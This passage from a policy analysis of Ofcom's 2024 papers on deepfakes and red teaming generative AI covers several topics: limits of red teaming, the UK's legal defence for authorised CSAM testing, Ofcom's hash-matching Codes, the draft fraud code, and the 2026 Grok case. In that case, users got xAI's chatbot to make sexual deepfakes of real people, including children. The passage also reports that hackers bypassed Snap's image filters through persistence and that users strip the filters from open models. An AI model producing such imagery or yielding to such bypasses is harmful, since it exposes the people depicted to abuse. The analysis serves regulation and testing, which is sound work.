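These difficulties are worse for the models that make deepfakes. A reviewer can judge a picture at a glance, but a video has many frames and often a soundtrack, and a recording may last several minutes, so reviewing them takes longer and reviewers miss more harmful content. If users can upload a photograph for the model to alter, testers must vary the photographs as well as the words. Ofcom's chatbot example avoids most of these problems because it produces only text and still images, so its figure of 143 days may be a poor guide to how much work it takes to test a video generator.

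Red teams also have less time than the attackers they imitate, who may spend hours on one conversation if they are determined. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that takes a long exchange to expose, such as one of more than 20 turns, because ordinary users would not get that far. This is a bad rule for fraud or sexual deepfakes, where the people who do the damage are persistent, though it is reasonable when the concern is a child coming across something by accident. When Snap paid outside hackers for each vulnerability they found in its AI image features, a member of its safety team was surprised that many of them got past the filters through creativity and persistence despite knowing little about AI.

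Testers may have to look at the kind of material they are trying to prevent. Anthropic has said that its attack prompts can cause anxiety and offence even without the outputs. It set up online spaces where its testers could support one another. Snap and HackerOne, which ran Snap's hacking programme, blurred explicit images until a tester chose to see them. More automation would further reduce testers' exposure but leave more of the judgement to classifiers.

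Independent red teaming could check a company's results, but some developers forbid it, and testers who go ahead risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and colleagues, whom Ofcom cites, describe researcher access programmes that favoured people aligned with the company's values. By 2024, journalists and campaigners had run only a few independent tests, which mostly used a small number of prompts or covered only open models. Developers often keep their own findings private, so a customer may have little evidence beyond the developer's claim that a model did well.

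Industry had not agreed on a standard for red teaming either by July 2024, although the international standards body ISO had published standards on the quality and risk management of AI in general. The US standards institute NIST was about to issue guidelines, and Google DeepMind had proposed a method called STAR, which was not widely used. Some developers feared that a prescriptive standard would lock in one approach too early. That is a fair objection to prescribing particular attacks, which date quickly, but a much weaker one to a reporting standard, which could just require firms to disclose how many prompts of each kind they used, who judged the answers and how often the judges were wrong.

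Even when red teaming is done well, the fixes that follow can be ineffective. In 2023 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that OpenAI's and Google's chatbots were producing false narratives to the same degree as five months earlier, although both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. Fixes to open models are even less secure, because users can remove the filters or retrain the model, so that it is no longer the one the developer tested.

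### Testing for child sexual abuse material

UK law makes it a crime to make or possess CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM, so in 2024 a tester who got a model to produce it could face prosecution. Ofcom mentioned an indirect method from Thorn, a child safety technology organisation, in which testers check separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. A model that can do both can probably combine them. The method is useful for identifying models with this capability, but it can't show whether a filter meant to block the combination works.

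The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025) described companies as "legally blocked" from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or at serious legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and works to remove child abuse images online, made the same complaint in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Ministers proposed a legal defence for authorised testers in November 2025. The UK Government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and the foundation as possible testers.

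The result is section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026. It only lets the Secretary of State create the defence through regulations, and only for people the Secretary of State has authorised. Parliament must approve the regulations, and ministers do not appear to have made any yet. Until they do, section 111 does not protect a developer who tests a model directly for CSAM.

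Ministers could extend the defence to people who test whether an image generator will make sexual deepfakes, because the Act's list of relevant offences includes creating a purported intimate image of an adult. They may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. The UK Government also promised to bring together experts to help design safeguards against leaks and support for the researchers' well-being.

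None of this requires developers to test their models. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the proposal but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. A voluntary scheme will mostly attract developers who already want to know what their models can do.

Section 72 of the same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence had not come into force by the summer of 2026. The UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the testing defence could let approved organisations possess such tools to study what they can do. The Act gives Ofcom a separate defence, which does not depend on the regulations, for its online safety work.

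### Ten practices and six questions

Several of Ofcom's ten good practices concern the quality of the testing. Ofcom advises firms to define the harm clearly, recruit testers with varied backgrounds and expertise, and match the resources to the model's risks. They should also test again after every major change, keep up with new research, and use other kinds of evaluation. The remaining practices matter more to whether the testing has any effect. Firms should set metrics and safety thresholds, share the results, and be prepared to add safeguards or cancel the release.

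A safety threshold is a failure rate above which the firm would call the model unsafe. Ofcom doesn't say when to set it, but the firm needs to do so before it sees the results. Otherwise, a firm that has already announced a launch date will find it easy to decide that a 3% failure rate is acceptable. The firm should also choose a core set of prompts in advance, or it can get under the threshold by using easier ones. For the worst harms, a percentage may be the wrong kind of threshold, because one successful attack is enough to justify a fix.

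Ofcom wants firms to share their results as widely as possible and to document their methods so that others can reproduce them. Taken literally, this would include publishing attacks that still work. A firm could reasonably publish the failure rates and types of attack straight away, but withhold the working prompts until it has fixed the weakness.

Cancelling a release is the hardest of these practices to follow, and experts told Ofcom that some firms are so eager to launch that they skip even the fixes. But companies have held products back. OpenAI, for example, limited access to Voice Engine, which generates synthetic speech, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse. Deciding whether to release matters most for an open model, because the developer can't recall the files once people have downloaded them.

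Ofcom ended with six questions. Parliament has partly answered the one about CSAM by creating a route to authorised testing, though testers cannot use it until ministers make the regulations. The OpenAI figures partly answer the question about cost, and suggest that Ofcom's estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. Ofcom also asked what it could reasonably expect of small services, which automated tools were on the way, and whether red teaming would ever work well for audio and video, but its own evidence does not settle these questions.

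It is unclear whether there are more cases where red teaming led to new safeguards that were shown to make a model safer. Voice Engine is not one, because OpenAI restricted access to the product instead of fixing it. NewsGuard's finding is evidence to the contrary. To show this convincingly, a company would have to run the same attacks before and after a fix, add new attacks from people who know what the fix is, and publish both sets of results.

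## What regulators and companies did after the papers

The two papers' influence is clearest where Ofcom did something it had announced in 2024, or where another document cites them. Neither paper was binding, so later rules did not necessarily result from them. Parliament and the EU also passed new laws on AI images in these years. Those laws had other causes, though they were mostly consistent with the papers.

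### Reception

Lawyers read the deepfakes paper mainly as a sign of what might become compulsory later. The day after publication, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) told readers that the paper was not guidance, but advised upstream firms to pay careful attention because any future AI legislation was likely to cover them. It also quoted Ofcom's statement that there was "no excuse for these services to sit idle" while the Codes were unfinished, although the paper itself imposed no requirements. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert nevertheless described the red teaming paper as guidance, listing it as *Issued Office of Communications guidance on Red Teaming for GenerativeAI Harms*.

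Those who wanted stronger measures mostly wanted legislation. Taylor Wessing reported that campaigners were still calling for a UK law on generative AI models, and that the new Labour government had talked about legislating for the most powerful ones but had not proposed a bill. Similar arguments came up at a Westminster Media Forum event, described in Biometric Update's *UK faces down threat of deepfakes that demean, defraud, disinform*. Tami Hoffman of the news company ITN said, "We cannot let tech companies write the rules for their own businesses." Javahir Askari of techUK, a trade association, thought people often sensationalised the deepfake threat, and asked for an "online safety sandbox" where developers could work together. Neither was replying to Ofcom, but Hoffman's complaint applies to both papers because companies can decline to do what Ofcom only encourages.

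Ofcom says it used this format because discussion papers let it share research and encourage debate, and because it can draw on them later when it carries out its legal functions. It also had little choice, because its first Codes were still drafts, a new measure needs a consultation and Parliament's approval, and no Code could have bound model developers outside the Act.

### What became of the 2024 promises

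At the end of the deepfakes paper, Ofcom said it would study how deepfakes help fraudsters, to inform a code on fraudulent advertising, and how they contribute to gender-based abuse, to inform guidance on protecting women and girls. It also planned to explore measures against synthetic CSAM, support media literacy research and talk to the Government about gaps in the law. Over the following year, it would examine techniques such as hashing and forensic detection, some of which it might include in a Code.

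Ofcom finished its year of study roughly on time. In June 2025 it consulted on additions to the Codes, including hash matching, and in July it published the Attribution Toolkit. Its guidance on women and girls, published in November 2025, asks services to act on intimate image abuse, misogynistic abuse and coordinated pile-ons, and to improve their reporting tools. Ofcom plans to report in summer 2027 on how far the industry has complied, and says it may ask the Government to strengthen the Act if progress is poor.

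In late 2024, Ofcom published a discussion paper on media literacy that considered, among other things, whether personalised AI content could trap people in information bubbles, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom publishes paper on generative AI and media literacy* (2024). Ofcom's draft media literacy recommendations of September 2025 are more relevant here because they directly request the measures in its 2024 paper on deepfake defences. As Wiggin (2025) summarises them, platforms, broadcasters and streaming services should help people judge the credibility of what they see, using tools such as watermarking, metadata and AI labels. These recommendations are not part of a Code.

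The fraud code took longest. Ofcom published a draft on 10 July 2026, almost two years after the paper, and plans a final decision by mid-2027, according to Wiggin's *Fraudulent advertising*. The code would cover paid-for adverts on the biggest search services and on "Category 1" platforms, the most widely used social networks and similar services. There are eleven Category 1 platforms, according to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026).

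Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) lists deepfakes and the impersonation of public figures among the warning signs that an advert may be fraudulent, but it focuses mainly on checking advertisers. Platforms would have to confirm that people opening an advertising account work for the business they claim to represent, and that anyone advertising financial services is legally allowed to. This is a sensible way round the weaknesses of deepfake detection, because a platform can refuse an unauthorised investment firm's advert without working out whether Martin Lewis's appearance in it is real.

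### Which measures have reached the Codes

By early December 2026, Ofcom had added more detection to its Codes or decided to do so, but measures for marking AI content had only reached the draft media literacy recommendations.

| Measure | Where Ofcom recommends it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching for intimate images | Illegal content Codes | In force since 30 September 2026 |
| Hash matching for CSAM on more services | Additions to the Codes | Decided in November 2026, awaiting Parliament |
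| Hash matching for terrorism content | Additions to the Codes | Decided in November 2026, awaiting Parliament |
| Detecting CSAM that nobody has identified before | Additions to the Codes | Decided in November 2026, awaiting Parliament |
| Testing AI tools that make adverts | Draft fraud code | Final decision due by mid-2027 |
| Watermarks, metadata and AI labels | Draft media literacy recommendations | Consultation closed in December 2025 |

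Ofcom brought the intimate image measure forward, citing an urgent need to better protect women and girls, and published its decision that May in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026). In September, it warned firms in *Ofcom to crack down on spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes* (2026) that they had weeks left to comply. A service without hash matching must show that it limits the spread of these images equally well by other means.

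Ofcom recommends StopNCII, a database of image fingerprints run by the online safety charity SWGfL. Victims can create a fingerprint on their own device without sharing the image, and participating platforms can use it to block copies before anyone sees them there. This helps someone whose former partner is threatening to post a photograph they both have, but it is less useful against a deepfake the victim has never seen.

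Ofcom has begun to enforce the measure. By 26 October it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it has not named, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked UK visitors instead. Blocking keeps the images from most people in the UK, but a British victim's picture may still be available abroad.

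Ofcom's November decisions appear on its 2025 consultation page, *Online Safety: Additional Safety Measures* (2025), updated on 16 November 2026. The most important for synthetic CSAM is the recommendation that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified images, which hash matching alone would miss. Ofcom also makes clear that pornographic services where users share content should use hash matching for CSAM, and recommends banning users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

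The deepfakes paper most plausibly contributed to the measure on intimate images, because Ofcom had promised to examine hashing for deepfakes and then recommended it for sexual ones. But not all of the changes can be credited to the paper. Ofcom was already recommending hash matching for CSAM on some services before it decided to extend the measure, and the Internet Watch Foundation says in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that its own evidence shaped the new rules.

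Ofcom has been slower to recommend automated detection of other harms. In its 2025 consultation, it proposed tools to detect fraud and illegal suicide content. In July 2026, Ofcom (2026) said in *Big Tech must tackle scourge of scam adverts* that detailed proposals on filtering out fraudulent adverts would follow in the autumn. In its November statement, it instead promised to consult in spring 2027 on detecting "a broader range of harms".

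### Red teaming by another name

The draft fraud code comes closest to requiring red teaming. Large platforms increasingly give advertisers AI tools that produce text, images, audio and video. Under the draft, a platform that offers such a tool should ensure that someone tests whether and how a fraudster could use it to make scam adverts. Ofcom does not call this red teaming in its summary, but trying to make a scam advert with the tool is what the 2024 paper described.

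Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom consults about draft code on fraudulent advertising* (2026) interprets the proposal as requiring platforms to fix the weaknesses they find in testing. Ofcom says the same in its overview, but the summary of the measure mentions only the testing. The summary sets no acceptable failure rate and does not mention a second test after the fix. The 2024 worked example has the same gaps, which the final code could close. If they remain, a platform could run a weak test and call itself compliant.

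The measure also covers only a platform's own advertising tools and one type of harm, so a fraudster can make the same video with a different generator and upload it. It would still be a considerable change from 2024, when Ofcom could only suggest that firms attack their own models.

### Grok

A very public case in January 2026 tested the papers' ideas about prevention. Users were getting the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the account creating intimate images of people, according to an update to *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (Ofcom, 2026).

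The situation closely resembles the worked example in Ofcom's red teaming paper, where the service tests its chatbot by attacking it, then delays the launch. Ofcom is now investigating, among other things, whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content on its service. A test of that kind would have been an obvious part of the assessment.

X's response supports Ofcom's view that prevention is a suitable defence against sexual deepfakes. If X's account is accurate, it introduced restrictions ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, which suggests that the obstacle had not been technical. But X's statement doesn't show how well the restrictions worked. Ofcom planned to gather its own evidence through a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural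 audit of X and Grok*. Its October update on the case gives no results from the audit.

The episode also supports Ofcom's doubts about labels. Many viewers could already tell the images were AI-generated because they came from an account that was openly a chatbot, but knowing this did not help the people pictured.

Ofcom's powers were as awkward as the 2024 papers had implied. It could investigate X because X is a social network. But Grok also exists as a separate service, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. It could only consider whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. Whether Ofcom's investigation covered a request could therefore depend on where the user typed it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, could look more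 widely. On 3 February it opened an investigation into both companies that covers how they developed and deployed Grok. The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 26 January.

The case was still open in the autumn. Ofcom gave an update in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) and details on the official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. After X fixed it, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding. It is now concentrating on X's duties to protect people from illegal content.

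As of October, Ofcom was still gathering evidence to decide whether it had grounds to issue a provisional notice, which would formally set out its case and allow X to respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It is too early to say whether Ofcom can punish a failure of this kind under the Act, but an investigation that had already lasted nine months is a poor substitute for testing the chatbot before launch.

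### Chatbots and nudification tools in UK law

UK law has now reached nudification tools, but most of the planned rules for chatbots are still to come.

Creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, has been an offence since 6 February 2026, even if nobody shares the image. Since 29 June it has also been an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for producing such images, according to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026). This second offence applies to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). It covers the people Ofcom thought least likely to watermark anything voluntarily and doesn't depend on their cooperation, but prosecutors have to find them, and some will be abroad.

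The Crime and Policing Act also gives platforms 48 hours to take down an intimate image after someone reports it. A provider commits a crime if Ofcom orders it to comply with requirements on intimate images and it doesn't. Ofcom has promised to consult by the end of 2026 on changing its Codes to match.

Ministers have so far delivered less on chatbots than they promised. In February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the Government would "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties", as DW reported. The Act that followed in April only gave ministers the power to impose such duties later. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* also notes that the power covers only illegal material and its use in crimes. A chatbot that encourages self-harm without breaking the law would need different rules.

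Some of those may come through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. According to LexBlog, the Government said in July that it would require regular breaks for under-18s using chatbots and act against services that give dangerous mental health advice, possibly by banning some chatbots. The Government plans to put regulations before Parliament within a year.

It would be hard to show that the 2024 papers caused any of this. Ofcom probably had some influence as an adviser, since it had promised to discuss gaps in the law with the Government and said in February 2026 that it was supporting the Government's work on chatbots. But DW describes the chatbot plan as a response to the international backlash against Grok. The offence of creating an intimate deepfake comes from an Act that Parliament passed in 2025, before the Grok scandal.

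### Other regulators

The clearest citation of the papers comes from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which consists of Ofcom and the UK's competition, data protection and financial regulators. The DRCF's *Call for Input*, published in June 2026, adopts the 2024 definition of a deepfake word for word and refers to both *Deepfake Defences* and the Toolkit. This shows that the papers had influence, although Ofcom, as a member of the forum, is partly citing its own work.

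The forum also chose the older of two definitions, which does not mention intent. On its page for the Toolkit, Ofcom describes deepfakes as content "deliberately designed to misrepresent someone or something". Adding intent helps to exclude some innocent pictures, but it makes moderation harder because a file rarely shows what its maker intended. The forum's definition avoids that problem but is still ambiguous about satire.

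The forum asks which watermarking and metadata tools organisations use, what evidence there is that they work in practice, and how anyone has validated that evidence. It also asks whether labels have unintended consequences and how firms test their safeguards. Ofcom had raised versions of most of these questions in 2024. The forum left out sexual deepfakes because of the investigations already under way, so the answers will include little about the type for which marking seems least useful.

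In February 2026, the Home Office announced a plan for a framework to evaluate deepfake detectors. Independent tests would improve on developers' own figures. The plan is better seen as a parallel development than as a result of Ofcom's paper.

Marking has been a legal duty in the EU since August 2026, while the UK still relies on developers to do it voluntarily. The two are closer on nudification apps. The UK made supplying these tools a crime, and the EU's ban took effect about five months later, on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU ban is part of the AI Act, its law regulating AI products.

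### What companies have changed

The easiest changes to document came after a regulator had opened a case or set a deadline. X restricted Grok after Ofcom contacted the company and amid an international outcry, and it fixed the gap in its age checks after Ofcom pointed it out. Some high-risk services began to adopt StopNCII around the time the Code measure came into force, when an enforcement programme was already running. None of this shows that companies acted on the 2024 papers, in which Ofcom asked for voluntary action and set no penalty for ignoring the request.

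Progress on marking is harder to measure. Many organisations had joined C2PA by July 2024, but joining a standards body does not oblige a platform to read the metadata or show users a label. Respondents to the Toolkit's survey were asked whether they had ever seen a label, but their answers do not establish how often platforms apply them. A better measure would be the share of known AI images that each platform labels after an ordinary upload. Ofcom could measure this by posting marked files from test accounts, much as it planned to use its own accounts to examine Grok.
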